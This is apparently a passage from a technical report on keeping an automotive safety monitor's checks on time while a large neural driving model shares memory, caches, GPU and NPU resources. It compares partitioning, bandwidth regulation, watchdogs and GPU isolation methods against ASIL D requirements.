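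In the running example, a network at full bandwidth moves 1.2 GB during a 4.5 ms check and delays the check by 1.5 ms, so κ is about 1.2 ms per gigabyte. Without safety margins, the 7 ms of slack allows 5.7 GB of network traffic. The memory can deliver only 2.7 GB in 10 ms, so Ripple would not need to slow the network. If the deadline were 4 ms, the allowance would be 0.8 GB, enough for two layers of Qwen3-8B.

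Zhang and Ma tested four combinations of tasks and models, each with seven deadline settings. Ripple was the only method that always met the target of no more than 2% late jobs for any task. In one combination, each deadline was 50% longer than the task's 99th-percentile time when the models were idle. Without any control of the GPU, 99.7% of the worst task's jobs were late. Ripple reduced this to 0.78%, and the language model slowed from 9.55 to 7.00 tokens per second. Pausing the models whenever a protected job ran left 84% of the worst task's jobs late, because the pause took effect only after the model had finished its current pass.

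In two one-hour runs, no task missed more than 1.1% of its deadlines in any 100-second window. But when the researchers disturbed the system with a three-second memory copy on the GPU, 3.2% to 3.7% of each task's jobs were late over 100 seconds. Ripple, which controls only the GPU work it schedules itself, therefore missed its target.

A 2% miss rate may be acceptable for a robot that can use a slightly old obstacle map, but it would be a weak guarantee for the monitor. At 100 checks per second, it permits 7,200 late checks an hour. In a 100-second window, 200 of the 10,000 checks could be late in a row, leaving the car without a timely check for two seconds, during which it would travel 50 metres at 90 km/h.

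One late check may be harmless if the next is on time, so a limit on consecutive late checks would be more useful than an average. To guarantee such a limit, engineers need an upper bound on the delay under any traffic the network can produce. Ripple estimates delays from finished jobs, so it cannot bound the delay from traffic patterns that have not yet occurred. If the monitor relied on Ripple to finish on time, Ripple's roughly 16,000 lines of Python, many of them hooks inside the software that runs the models, would also have to meet ASIL D.

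## Limiting the network's use of caches and memory bandwidth

Ripple protects a task by predicting how much the network will delay it, and that prediction can be wrong. Engineers can also set limits that hold whatever the network does. They can reserve part of a shared resource for the monitor, or cap the rate at which other programs use it.

### Dividing the cache

A cache is organized as a grid whose rows are called sets and whose columns are called ways. Part of a memory address determines the set, and the data can go into any way in that set. Engineers can reserve either sets or ways for the monitor.

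Page colouring reserves rows of the cache for the monitor. Operating systems hand out memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, and a page's position in memory determines which group of rows, called its colour, its data can occupy. If the hypervisor gives pages of certain colours only to the monitor, no other program can evict the monitor's data. The method needs no special hardware, but it works only with small pages, because a large page can span every colour. On the Rockchip RK3588, a single 2 MB page contains all 64 colours.

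Way partitioning reserves columns of the cache and requires hardware support. Many recent Arm chips provide it through the DynamIQ Shared Unit, which connects up to eight cores and contains their shared L3 cache. The unit divides the cache's 16 ways into four groups, and a register determines which groups each core may fill. A core can read data from any way, so the monitor can still fetch the network's proposed path.

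*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by running computer-vision programs on one core and a stress program on another. Both methods reduced the slowdown caused by the stress program, and neither was consistently better. But the comparison left three gaps.

When a Cortex-A55 core writes more than about 64 KB without a break, it starts streaming its writes straight to memory, bypassing the L3 cache. Partitioning the cache does not prevent this, and can slow the protected program further by leaving it with less cache. On the RK3568, a tracking program took 1.6 times as long beside a writing core when they shared the whole cache, and 2.8 times as long when it had a quarter of the cache to itself. Turning off streaming mode made partitioning useful again. Another program, with three quarters of the cache, then took 1.7 times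 as long instead of 6.1 times.

Partitioning the cache also moves some of the contention to main memory. A stress program with only a small part of the cache has more cache misses, so it sends more requests to DRAM, and the protected program's requests have to wait behind them.

The third gap affects only chips with another level of cache. On the Jetson AGX Orin, all the core clusters share a 4 MB cache below the L3 caches, which the researchers left undivided. When the protected program had half of the L3 cache or less, it slowed down more than it did without partitioning. Interference was much lower when the stress program ran in a different cluster, which has its own L3 cache. A carmaker using this chip should therefore give the monitor a whole cluster. The tests did not include the GPU, which also uses the 4 MB cache.

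Pradhan and colleagues had to change the boot firmware to control the partitions from Linux, because the firmware normally blocks access to the registers. In a car, the firmware must keep blocking access from the network's operating system, because a bug in Linux could otherwise give the monitor's cache ways to the network.

### Dividing the memory banks

PALLOC, a memory allocator for Linux, applies page colouring to DRAM. It gives programs pages from separate banks, so the network cannot close a row that the monitor is using or keep the monitor's bank busy. Engineers first need to know which address bits select the bank, and chipmakers often don't publish this.

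In *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) worked out these bank maps by timing accesses to pairs of addresses, because alternating reads take longer when the two addresses lie in different rows of the same bank. On a Raspberry Pi 4, three address bits select one of eight banks, and all three lie above the 4 KB page offset. Each page therefore fits in one bank, which is ideal for PALLOC.

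Reserving banks is harder on the Orin. It has 256 banks, and each of the eight bits in a bank's number depends on several address bits. Some of these lie within the page offset, so even a 4 KB page is spread over at least eight banks. An allocator could still reserve banks in groups, but a 2 MB page covers all 256, so the network's memory would have to consist of small pages, which slow down address translation.

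Even with private banks, the monitor and the network share the memory controller's queues and the data bus. The bank map can also change. The Raspberry Pi 5 supports four maps, and its default changed recently. A firmware update that changes the map could undo the partition without causing an error.

### Budgets enforced by software

Partitioning does not limit how much traffic the network sends, so engineers usually combine it with bandwidth regulation. The best-known software regulator is MemGuard, which gives each processor core a budget of memory accesses per period. Zuepke, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *ETM²*, describe how it works:

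1. At the start of a period, MemGuard sets a hardware counter in the core to the budget.
2. The counter tracks events such as cache misses that go to memory.
3. If the core uses up its budget, the counter raises an interrupt and MemGuard stops the core.
4. A timer interrupt ends the period, restores the budget and restarts the core.

The period is typically 1 ms, because handling interrupts more often would take too much time. Within a period, a core can spend its whole budget in one burst. A core that reads 30 gigabytes per second uses up a budget of 1 MB in about 33 µs. This would matter for a task that has to finish within 100 µs, but the monitor in the running example has 10 ms, or ten periods, so the bursts largely average out. *ROSGuard* (Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes control at the millisecond level as acceptable for many robot applications.

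MemPol regulates faster by reading the counters from a separate core every few microseconds, but a core can still exceed its budget between readings. Zuepke and colleagues avoid this by using Arm cores' debug trace hardware, which can count accesses and raise an interrupt by itself. They could not use it on the Orin, where the necessary interrupt is unavailable, and production systems normally disable access to debugging hardware for security.

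The safety argument has a more serious problem if MemGuard is part of the Linux system that hosts the network, because the monitor's protection then depends on QM software. ROSGuard has the same weakness because it runs as an ordinary robot-software component on Linux.

*H-MBR* (Oliveira, Costa and colleagues, 2025) moves the budgets into the Bao hypervisor, where the network's operating system cannot change them. Each virtual machine gets a budget and a period, fixed when engineers build the system, and can divide its budget unevenly among its cores. In a test on a chip with four Cortex-A53 cores, one core ran automotive benchmarks under Linux while the other three wrote continuously to memory. Without regulation, the worst-affected benchmark took 2.3 times as long as it did alone. It still took 1.45 times as long when the writing cores had a budget of 100 accesses every 10 µs, and approached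 its normal speed only when that budget was cut to about 50. If each access moves a 64-byte cache line, those budgets are 640 and 320 MB per second, a small fraction of what a GPU uses.

The regulation itself added almost no delay to the protected benchmarks. It slowed the regulated machine by 14% with a 1 µs period and by less than 1% with a 10 µs period. With a 2 µs period, the slowdown was less than 1% according to the paper's abstract but 2% according to its results.

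All of these regulators count accesses by processor cores. A GPU's requests do not pass through those counters, and stopping a core does not stop work the GPU has already begun. Software budgets can therefore control the network's pre-processing and post-processing but not most of its traffic. Oliveira and colleagues leave GPUs and AI accelerators to future work.

### Regulators in the interconnect

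A hardware regulator can sit where an accelerator's requests enter the interconnect, so it needs no cooperation from the accelerator. In *AXI-REALM*, Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) built one for AXI4, a widely used standard for connections within a chip. Their regulator addresses three ways an accelerator can delay a core.

The first limit is on the length of the network's requests. Many interconnects serve their users in turn, one request at a time, so a core that asks for a single word may have to wait while an accelerator receives a burst of 256. AXI-REALM splits long bursts into short pieces, so the core waits for one piece at most. In a test without splitting, each access by the core took 266 clock cycles instead of 11, and the core copied data at 1% of its normal speed. With single-word pieces, it reached 68%.

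An accelerator can also reserve the write channel before its data is ready, which blocks the other devices. AXI-REALM holds each write in a buffer and forwards it only when all the data has arrived. Finally, it gives each device a bandwidth budget per period, much as MemGuard does, but counts and enforces it in hardware. With the budgets set to favour the core, it ran at more than 95% of its normal speed.

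These results come from a synthetic test on Carfield, an open-source research chip design for cars and similar systems, in which the core copied data from on-chip memory. When the core instead copied from DRAM through a shared cache, the accelerator evicted the core's data from the cache. Splitting the bursts then raised the core's speed only from 4% to 23% of normal in the hardest case, and Benz and colleagues recommend adding cache partitioning. The regulators took up 1.4% of the chip's area. A carmaker can't add them to a finished chip, so it has to use whatever the chipmaker provides.

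Arm's standard for such controls is Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM). The operating system gives each program a label, which accompanies its memory requests. Each cache, interconnect or memory controller that supports MPAM can apply the limits set for that label. But most MPAM features are optional, and chipmakers may implement the same feature differently.

*A First Practical Look at Arm's MPAM for Real-Time Systems* (Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from the first measurements on a commercial chip, the CIX CD8180, which has twelve cores and a 12 MB L3 cache. Seven cores running a stress program made a vision benchmark on another core take eight times as long. Reserving ten of the cache's twelve ways for the benchmark reduced the slowdown to three times.

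The bandwidth control was much less predictable. It assigns each label a "stride" from 0 to 63, and a higher stride should give a program a smaller share of the bandwidth when demand exceeds supply. Switching the feature on substantially reduced the benchmark's slowdown, but raising the stress programs' stride from 0 to 63 made almost no further difference. In one test, a higher stride nearly doubled the bandwidth of the program it should have restricted. The researchers could not explain this. They found no MPAM support in the chip's interconnect and could not determine whether the memory controller had any. Even if the stride worked as specified, it would only set a relative share, whereas the monitor needs an upper bound on its delay.

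### The bandwidth that memory can guarantee

A bandwidth cap protects the monitor only if engineers know how much traffic is harmless. Sullivan and colleagues show that this amount is small and has hardly changed across memory generations.

Memory is fast because many banks work in parallel. In the worst case, every request goes to the same bank and to a different row from the one before. The bank then has to switch rows for each request, which takes a fixed time called the row cycle time, tRC. A request usually fetches one 64-byte cache line, so the guaranteed bandwidth is

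64 bytes / tRC.

With a tRC of 60 ns, the guaranteed bandwidth is 1.07 gigabytes per second. Adding banks or speeding up the data bus raises the peak but not the guaranteed bandwidth, because tRC depends on the electrical properties of the memory cells.

The researchers checked the formula by sending requests only to different rows of one bank. Once a single core had enough requests in flight, running the test on four cores gave no more bandwidth.

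| Machine | Banks | Peak bandwidth | Guaranteed, by the formula | Guaranteed, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 8 | 12.8 GB/s | 1.07 GB/s | 0.94 GB/s |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 16 | 17.1 GB/s | 1.07 GB/s | 0.95 GB/s |
| Intel desktop | 128 | 34.1 GB/s | 1.36 GB/s | 1.32 GB/s |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 256 | 204.8 GB/s | 1.07 GB/s | 1.04 GB/s |

The tRC for the Orin is an estimate because the data sheet for its memory was not available, but the measurement agrees with it. The guaranteed bandwidth on that chip is about 0.5% of the peak.

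Traffic concentrated on one bank also delays other programs the most. Suppose a program sends one request to each of eight banks and has to wait for all eight. A second program that spreads eight requests evenly over the same banks delays the first by at most one request, but if it sends all eight to one bank, it may delay the first by eight.

Sullivan and colleagues tested this with a program that read a large array on one core while three other cores ran stress programs. On the Raspberry Pi 5, writes to a single bank made the reading program take 88 times as long, although the stress programs wrote less than 440 MB per second. Of the four stress patterns tested, this one slowed the reading program the most despite using the least bandwidth, while reading from all banks slowed it the least despite using the most.

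### Fourteen seconds per word fragment

A regulator that counts only total traffic cannot distinguish harmful access patterns from harmless ones. To guarantee the monitor's timing, engineers would have to set the cap low enough for the case where all the network's requests go to one bank.

The running example gives a rough idea of that cap. The monitor has 7 ms to spare in every 10 ms. If each of the network's requests delays it by one row cycle of 60 ns, it can tolerate about 117,000 requests per period, or 7.5 MB. The cap is then

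(7 ms / 10 ms) × 1.07 GB/s ≈ 0.75 GB/s.

This ignores blocking in the cache and any reordering in the memory controller, so the true limit could be lower.

A cap at this level makes a large model too slow for driving. With 16-bit weights, Qwen3-8B reads 15.2 GB for each word fragment. On the Orin, this takes 74 ms at full bandwidth, 14 seconds at the guaranteed bandwidth, and 20 seconds under the cap for the running example. Storing the weights in 4 bits would cut these times to roughly a quarter, but the model would still be far too slow under the cap.

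Sullivan and colleagues propose a regulator that counts the accesses to each bank separately. If a program uses up its budget for one bank, the regulator holds back its requests to that bank while the others continue. The program's total bandwidth can then reach

budget per bank × number of banks.

The regulator sits inside the last-level cache, where it delays misses before they go to memory. Placing it between the cache and the memory controller, the option considered first, would have meant stalling a whole section of the cache and everything using it.

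The design was tested in simulation, with four processor cores, eight memory banks and no GPU or other accelerator. One core ran the protected program and the other three shared a budget. To keep the protected program's slowdown to about 10%, the budget had to be only 53 MB per second, a small fraction of the guaranteed bandwidth. Giving each bank its own budget of 53 MB per second, instead of applying one budget to all of memory, made seven ordinary workloads run 5.74 times as fast on average. But when a stress program wrote to all the banks, the protected program slowed by 13%, compared with 3% under the single budget. The regulator added less than 0.5% to the chip's area and reduced its maximum clock speed by 3%.

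On the Orin, a limit of 0.75 GB/s for each of 256 banks would allow 191 GB/s in total, and the model would need 80 ms per word fragment instead of 20 seconds. This estimate assumes that the network spreads its traffic evenly across the banks, and it is a long extrapolation from eight banks to 256. At 191 GB/s, the shared data bus would also be nearly full, which could by itself delay the monitor. The regulator identifies traffic by processor core, so a chip designer would have to extend it to the GPU.

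No chip that a carmaker can buy is known to regulate memory bandwidth per bank. The Intel, Arm and RISC-V standards for bandwidth control have no setting for individual banks. Sullivan and colleagues point out that chipmakers could keep the existing settings and apply each budget per bank, provided they documented it.

### Which traffic to plan for

Until then, engineers have to choose which traffic pattern to plan for. Zhang and Ma measured a 2.25-fold rise in memory latency while a GPU streamed data, and the monitor in the running example can tolerate a 6.8-fold rise, so on that evidence the network needs no cap. If engineers plan for the worst pattern instead, the cap slows the network to one word fragment every 20 seconds.

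The case for planning around normal traffic is that networks read their weights mostly in order, which spreads the requests over many banks. Altonaga Puente and colleagues call MemGuard's reliance on guaranteed bandwidth rather conservative, because it leaves most of the real bandwidth unused. Some regulators try to recover this bandwidth by adjusting budgets as programs run. *LMS-AR* (2026), for example, repeatedly estimates how much bandwidth each workload needs. That makes better use of the memory, but the bandwidth the network needs is unrelated to the interference the monitor can tolerate.

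The argument for assuming the worst access pattern is that the network is QM software, so nobody has shown that it will keep to its usual pattern. Harmful patterns can also arise by accident. On the Raspberry Pi 4, addresses 32 KB apart always fall in the same bank, so a program that stores a table in rows of 8,192 four-byte numbers and then reads down one column sends every request to one bank. The Orin's more complicated address map is much less vulnerable, because designers use such maps to spread regular patterns over the banks. The map makes the worst case unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and a software update could introduce a pattern that nobody has measured.

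For an ASIL D monitor, the second argument is stronger as long as a late check could cause a collision. It is much weaker if something else reliably stops the car whenever the monitor is late. Engineers can then set the budgets for normal memory traffic, because an unexpected pattern would cause an unnecessary stop rather than a collision.

### Stopping the car when the monitor is late

The usual device for this is a watchdog, a timer that triggers a safe state unless a program resets it in time. In the running example, the monitor would reset the watchdog at the end of each check. If a check has not finished within 10 ms, the watchdog signals the brake controller, which brakes to a stop without further instructions from the chip.

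A bad path that arrives just after one check has started waits up to 10 ms for the next, and the watchdog expires at most 10 ms after that. The car therefore starts to react within 20 ms, plus the watchdog's own delay, however slow the memory becomes. At 90 km/h, it travels half a metre in those 20 ms. With a twentyfold rise in memory latency and no watchdog, it would travel 1.3 metres before starting to react.

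A simple reset signal shows only that some code ran, and a faulty monitor could skip the check and still reset the timer, so engineers use stricter forms of supervision. A windowed watchdog also treats a reset that comes too early as a fault. Deadline supervision measures the time between two points in the program, such as the start and end of a check. In a question-and-answer scheme, the watchdog sends a number and the monitor must return a result that it can compute only by completing every step of the check. The answer should also depend on the age of the radar data, because a check that finishes on time may still have used an old map of obstacles.

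The watchdog can greatly reduce the hazard rate. In the earlier example of crowded streets, where the monitor was late with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the hazard rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the watchdog stops the car in time in 99 of 100 cases where the monitor is late, the rate falls to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, half the target.

A watchdog that stops the car whenever a check is late might stop it too often. With 100 checks per second and crowded streets for 1% of the driving time, the monitor performs 3,600 checks in crowds per hour of driving. One in 10,000 of these is late, so the watchdog would stop the car about every three hours if the late checks were isolated. The network's own errors stop it only once in a hundred hours. Engineers could let the watchdog tolerate one late check, which adds 10 ms to the reaction time, or 25 cm at 90 km/h. This helps less if late checks come in groups, and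 they probably would, because the network's heavy memory traffic can last for many checks. Even with a watchdog, engineers therefore still need budgets that keep the monitor on time in normal driving.

A gentler first step is to cut off the network's memory traffic before the deadline passes. If the monitor's check is still running after 6 ms, for instance, a supervisor could block the GPU's access to memory and leave the monitor 4 ms to finish. Pausing the network in software may take too long because the model first has to finish the work it has already started. Even Ripple, Zhang and Ma's scheduler, can pause a model only at the end of a run of layers that the scheduler has already released. A hardware regulator such as AXI-REALM can act sooner because it can isolate an accelerator from the interconnect on command.

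The monitor may also wait for a device that never responds. A second part of AXI-REALM sets a time limit for each stage of a request. If a device exceeds a limit, the hardware ends the request with an error and can reset the device, so the waiting core can continue. The monitor still needs a watchdog for other kinds of hang.

The watchdog must not depend on anything that the network can disturb. It needs its own clock and power supply, because a stopped clock or a voltage dip could otherwise disable both it and the monitor. Its program and data must be stored outside the shared DRAM, or the memory traffic that delays the monitor will delay the watchdog too.

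The Linux system that hosts the network must not be able to write to the watchdog's registers, because a bug in that system could switch the watchdog off or keep resetting it while the monitor hangs. The signal to the brakes must not pass through the network's software or through an interrupt that the monitor's own cores have to handle. A separate microcontroller is the easiest way to meet these conditions. A safety island on the same chip can also work if it has its own clock, memory, power supply and connection to the brake controller.

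## Sharing a graphics processor or neural accelerator

A monitor that runs only on processor cores competes with the network for memory but not for the GPU. Some safety functions use the GPU too. Suppose the monitor in the running example also compares each proposed path with a lidar scan, and runs that comparison on the GPU as a small program called the safety kernel. The whole check still takes 3 ms when nothing else is running. But the monitor now has to wait for its turn on the GPU, and an error in the network's software may make the GPU unavailable to it.

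### How a GPU runs its work

A GPU program consists of kernels, functions that thousands of threads execute at once. The GPU groups the threads into blocks and assigns each block to a streaming multiprocessor (SM), which has its own arithmetic circuits, registers and first-level cache. All the SMs share a second-level (L2) cache and the memory behind it.

Each process that uses the GPU normally has its own context, which holds its address space, memory allocations and queues of waiting kernels. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's hardware gives each context a time slice in turn. Kernels from different processes therefore do not run at the same time.

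A kernel from a large network can occupy every SM. Software cannot stop a running kernel on demand, according to *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (Xing, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). The hardware can interrupt it when its time slice ends, but a kernel behind it in the same queue still has to wait for it to finish. In Zhang and Ma's tests, single operations of a vision-language model took up to almost 5 ms. Waiting for one that long would lengthen the monitor's check from 3 ms to almost 8 ms, and waiting for two would make it miss its 10 ms deadline.

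### Taking turns

With time slicing, the network and the monitor keep separate contexts. NVIDIA's *Tegra GPU Scheduling Improvements*, written for an older release of its car software, DRIVE OS 5.2, divides programs into high, medium and low priority. High-priority programs appear more often in the list from which the GPU takes its work. The longest wait for such a program is

(h − 1) × s + l + c + r,

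where h is the number of high-priority programs, s is the length of their slices, l is the length of a low-priority slice, c is the timeout for switching contexts, and r is the time needed to reset a program's channel, the path through which it sends work to the GPU. With the recommended 1.5 ms for l, and with 2.0 ms for c and 1.5 ms for r, a single high-priority program waits at most 5 ms.

The monitor's check would then take up to 8 ms. The check would be late if a second high-priority program had a slice of more than 2 ms. It could also be late if the monitor sent two kernels with CPU work in between, because the monitor might have to wait 5 ms for each. The monitor should therefore send all its GPU work at once and have a slice long enough to finish it.

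During its time slice, the safety kernel has all the SMs to itself, and the network's kernels generate no memory traffic. However, the L2 cache may still be full of the network's data. Xing and colleagues also estimate that each context switch takes roughly 100 µs.

The priorities also need protection. A process can set its own priority and slice length through environment variables, so the network's software could give itself high priority. NVIDIA lets a privileged program lock these settings, and that program would have to meet the monitor's ASIL.

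### Running side by side

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from several processes run at the same time. A server process merges their work into one context and one time-slice group, the unit to which the hardware assigns a time slice. MPS can limit the share of SMs that each process uses, but the processes still share the L2 cache and memory bandwidth.

Green contexts, which NVIDIA introduced in version 12.4 of its CUDA programming software, reserve particular SMs for a program. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) note in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* that the newest GPU generations assign SMs in groups of eight. By that rule, Thor's 20 SMs allow two partitions of eight.

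Researchers have also built tools that attach a mask to each kernel, listing the SMs it may use. Bakita and Anderson (2025), in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, present one that works on unmodified programs and adds less than a microsecond of overhead. They report that it enforces partitions more strictly than NVIDIA's own methods. But masks and green contexts divide only the SMs. Xing and colleagues note that programs sharing a GPU this way must share a context, so a fault in one can terminate all of them.

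Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU in hardware into instances that are close to being separate GPUs. NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* says that on data-centre GPUs, each instance has its own L2 cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory. It also says that MIG provides fault isolation.

MIG separates workloads less on Jetson Thor than on data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, a guide for its Jetson robotics computers, lists Thor instances with 6, 12 or 20 SMs, each with 0 GB of dedicated memory. In *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a user who tried the feature reports instances of 8 and 12 SMs, with both workloads sharing the same memory. The Jetson guide describes the isolation as "hardware-level" but does not include the promises NVIDIA makes about memory paths and faults in its data-centre guide.

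| Way of sharing | SMs | L2 cache and memory bandwidth | Faults in a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | One context at a time | One context at a time, but the cache keeps the other's data | Stay within its context |
| MPS | Shared, with optional limits | Shared | Most end every program |
| MPS with static partitions | Separate | Shared | Partly contained |
| Green contexts or masks | Separate | Shared | Can end every program in the context |
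| MIG on data-centre GPUs | Separate | Separate | Contained |
| MIG on Jetson Thor | Separate | Memory shared, L2 not specified | Not specified |

### What NVIDIA supports in cars

For cars, NVIDIA emphasises task priorities. It lists a hardware scheduler for high-, medium- and low-priority GPU tasks "in a Single VM" as a feature of DriveOS 7.0. Announcing version 7.2.5 for DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA said this scheduling lets automated driving, the instrument display and infotainment share the GPU inside one virtual machine, so the hypervisor does not separate them.

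Neither document mentions MIG or MPS, but both are short summaries, so this is weak evidence that the features are missing. MPS runs on Linux and QNX. DriveOS 7.2.5 includes CUDA 13.3, so green contexts are probably available. But a carmaker should not assume that DRIVE AGX Thor supports a feature because Jetson Thor does.

### How well partitions keep time

Martín and colleagues tested these methods with six image-classification networks. For each network, they found the highest rate at which it could process images alone without producing late results. They then ran it at that rate beside a second copy of itself, gradually increased the second copy's rate, and counted late results. This is a strict test because the first copy has almost no slack.

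On an A100, a data-centre GPU, a medium-sized network produced late results most often when the two copies took turns. MPS substantially reduced the number of late results, and MIG brought it close to zero. With a larger network, some results were late even under MIG when the second copy ran fast. The researchers conclude that MPS is unsuitable for highly critical systems.

Green contexts gave mixed results on NVIDIA's smaller chips. On a Jetson Orin Nano, each copy had four of the eight SMs, but many results were still late because the board reached its power limit and lowered the GPU's clock speed. On a Jetson AGX Orin, which has more power available, isolation was nearly as good as with MIG on the A100 when each copy had four SMs and the maximum clock speed was the same as on the Nano. Isolation also remained good in a test with four copies.

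These networks are small, and green contexts do not limit memory traffic, so the AGX Orin result may not hold for a large driving model.

The tests behind *PairSight* looked at single operations, using masks to give each of two programs its own SMs. The slowdown was defined as

δ = running time beside the other program / running time alone on the same SMs.

Operations that mostly calculate stayed near δ = 1 whatever ran beside them. Some operations that mostly move data took more than twice as long beside certain workloads, but hardly longer beside others. ResNet-50, a complete image classifier, took up to 1.31 times as long beside one network as beside another, even though its share of the SMs was the same.

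The researchers explain this with a formula much like the one for the monitor's check on processor cores:

T ≈ T_compute + N × (L + Q).

N is the number of accesses to the shared L2 cache and memory, L is the time each access takes when nothing else is running on the GPU, and Q is the extra wait caused by the other operation. Across 7,700 pairs of operations, an operation's slowdown was strongly correlated with its own memory use, but not significantly with any single measure of the operation running beside it. A safety kernel that keeps its data in registers and the first-level cache would therefore be much less prone to slowdown, whichever network ran beside it.

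The study also trained a model to predict the running time of a pair of programs before they run together. Its mean error was 4.3%, and about one prediction in ten was off by more than 10%. For language models not in its training data, the mean error was 30%, which fell to 13.5% after training on 100 new experiments per pair. The predictions are accurate enough to decide which programs to run together in a data centre, but like Ripple's estimates, they are not upper bounds.

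### One illegal memory access

Suppose a network kernel writes past the end of its allocated memory while the safety kernel is also using the GPU. The GPU's own MMU finds no valid translation for the address, records the fault and stalls the work in the network kernel's time-slice group. NVIDIA's driver then tries to resolve the fault. If it cannot, it tells the GPU's firmware that the fault is fatal, and the firmware removes all the work in the group.

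With time slicing, that group contains only the network, so the safety kernel's context survives, though the kernel may still have to wait. Liu and colleagues found that a group with an unresolved access cannot save its state, so the GPU cannot switch away from it in the usual way. The timeout and reset time in NVIDIA's formula presumably cover such cases. If they do, the wait stays within 5 ms and the monitor still meets its deadline. However, those values come from an older system, and engineers would have to measure them again on Thor.

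Under MPS, the safety kernel is in the same group, so both programs end. Liu and colleagues injected 14 kinds of fault into one of two programs sharing a GPU. Twelve kinds ended both programs. The other two occurred in the engine that copies data, where each program has its own group. For some faults, such as an illegal instruction, the SM's error signal does not identify the program responsible. For an illegal memory access, the hardware does record which program was responsible, but the firmware still removes the whole group. Memory faults of this general kind made up 94% of the errors in *Story of Two GPUs*, which covered 2.1 million hours of NVIDIA H100 operation.

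NVIDIA has started to address this. *Common Tasks*, part of its MPS documentation, describes static partitions in which each SM belongs to only one partition. From version r610 on, the driver can attribute an SM's error to one partition and end only the program responsible. NVIDIA calls this partial isolation and does not guarantee that it covers every failure. The description refers to faults triggered by SMs, and it is unclear whether these include illegal memory accesses, which the driver handles separately.

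Liu and colleagues built a more general repair for memory faults by changing about 1,000 lines of NVIDIA's open-source driver module. The modified driver redirects the illegal access to a dummy page, stops the shared group, ends the faulty program and then lets the others continue. The throughput of a language model on the same GPU did not visibly drop. However, the other programs resume only after the faulty one has ended, which took between 98 ms and about a second, depending on the test. A pause of a tenth of a second may not show on a throughput graph, but the monitor would miss about ten checks in that time.

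Each program has a standby copy outside MPS for faults that the driver module cannot intercept. The standby shares the program's weights in GPU memory, so it does not have to reload them, and it needs about 600 MB of its own. In one test, a language model was back at full speed after 355 ms.

| What happens after the fault | Delay | Distance at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing: the safety kernel waits for the reset | Up to 5 ms | 13 cm |
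| MPS with the repaired driver: it pauses | 0.1 to 1 s | 2.5 to 26 m |
| MPS with a standby: another copy takes over | 28 to 629 ms on one H100 | 0.7 to 16 m |
| MPS alone: the program restarts from scratch | 2.6 to 21 s | 66 to 530 m |
| MIG on a data-centre GPU: it continues | None expected | None |

The restart times are for an image classifier, an image generator and a language model, and a small safety kernel might start faster. But even the classifier needed 2.5 seconds to initialise before it loaded any weights. A large part of the delay therefore does not depend on the model's size.

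These delays have to fit inside the fault-tolerant time interval if the car needs the GPU's output to stay safe. In *COLA*'s simulations, a car at 25 km/h had 160 ms to respond to a hidden obstacle. The classifier's standby took 135 ms to catch up, which would leave 25 ms for the check and the brakes, and a restart would take far too long.

The monitor can avoid this problem by not waiting for the GPU to recover. If its code on the processor cores gets an error or no answer, it can command braking immediately. The code must set a time limit for the answer and never call a driver function that can block indefinitely. This works only for a machine that can stop safely.

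However the GPU is shared, overheating or an uncorrectable hardware error can make the whole GPU unavailable to both programs until it is reset. In its announcement, NVIDIA says that DriveOS 7.2.5 can recover the GPU without rebooting the system, but does not say how long this takes.

### Neural processing units

Many neural processing units (NPUs) can't switch between tasks in the middle of a computation. *MESC* (Guan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured how long an urgent task would have to wait on Gemmini, an open-source NPU, running networks of several sizes.

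| When the NPU can switch | Longest waits, in clock cycles | At the test system's 100 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a whole network | Several hundred million | Several seconds |
| After each operation or layer | Several million | Tens of milliseconds |
| After each instruction | About a hundredth of that or less | Tenths of a millisecond |

A commercial NPU runs at a much higher clock speed and does more work per cycle, so its waits would be shorter. But at 1 GHz, a wait of several million cycles still lasts several milliseconds, enough to use up much of the monitor's slack.

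Guan and colleagues modified Gemmini so that it can switch after any instruction:

1. The operating system stops the NPU from starting new instructions and waits for the current ones to finish.
2. It clears the queue of waiting instructions.
3. It copies intermediate results and the NPU's settings to main memory, along with the data in the NPU's local memory if the next task needs that space.
4. Later it copies everything back, restores the settings and sends the unfinished instructions again.

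Most of the cost comes from copying. Gemmini has 320 KB of local memory, and its connection to main memory moves 16 bytes per cycle, so saving everything takes at least

320 × 1,024 / 16 ≈ 20,500 cycles,

or 0.2 ms at 100 MHz. Restoring it takes as long again. Guan and colleagues reduced the average switching time by 20% to 30% by giving tasks separate sections of the local memory, so that some data could stay where it was. An NPU with more local memory needs more time or a faster connection, and the copying also adds traffic to the DRAM that the monitor uses.

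With switching, urgent tasks were blocked for less than 1/250 as long as without it. The changes added about 5% to the NPU's logic and power consumption. Without switching, every set of tasks missed deadlines once the system was about 85% busy.

The design does not protect against a broken network task. In the published procedure, the operating system turns off interrupts and repeatedly checks whether the NPU has finished its current instructions. If the NPU hangs, that loop never ends, so the processor core hangs too, along with any monitor on that core, even one that never uses the NPU. Before an ASIL D argument can rely on the loop, it needs a time limit and must reset the NPU when that limit expires.

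### Whether the monitor should use the accelerator

The simplest protection is to keep the monitor off the accelerator. The monitor then doesn't have to wait for its turn, and an illegal memory access by the network can't terminate it. The safety argument is also shorter, because a monitor that relies on a GPU needs evidence that the GPU's large, mostly closed-source driver and firmware deliver results correctly and on time.

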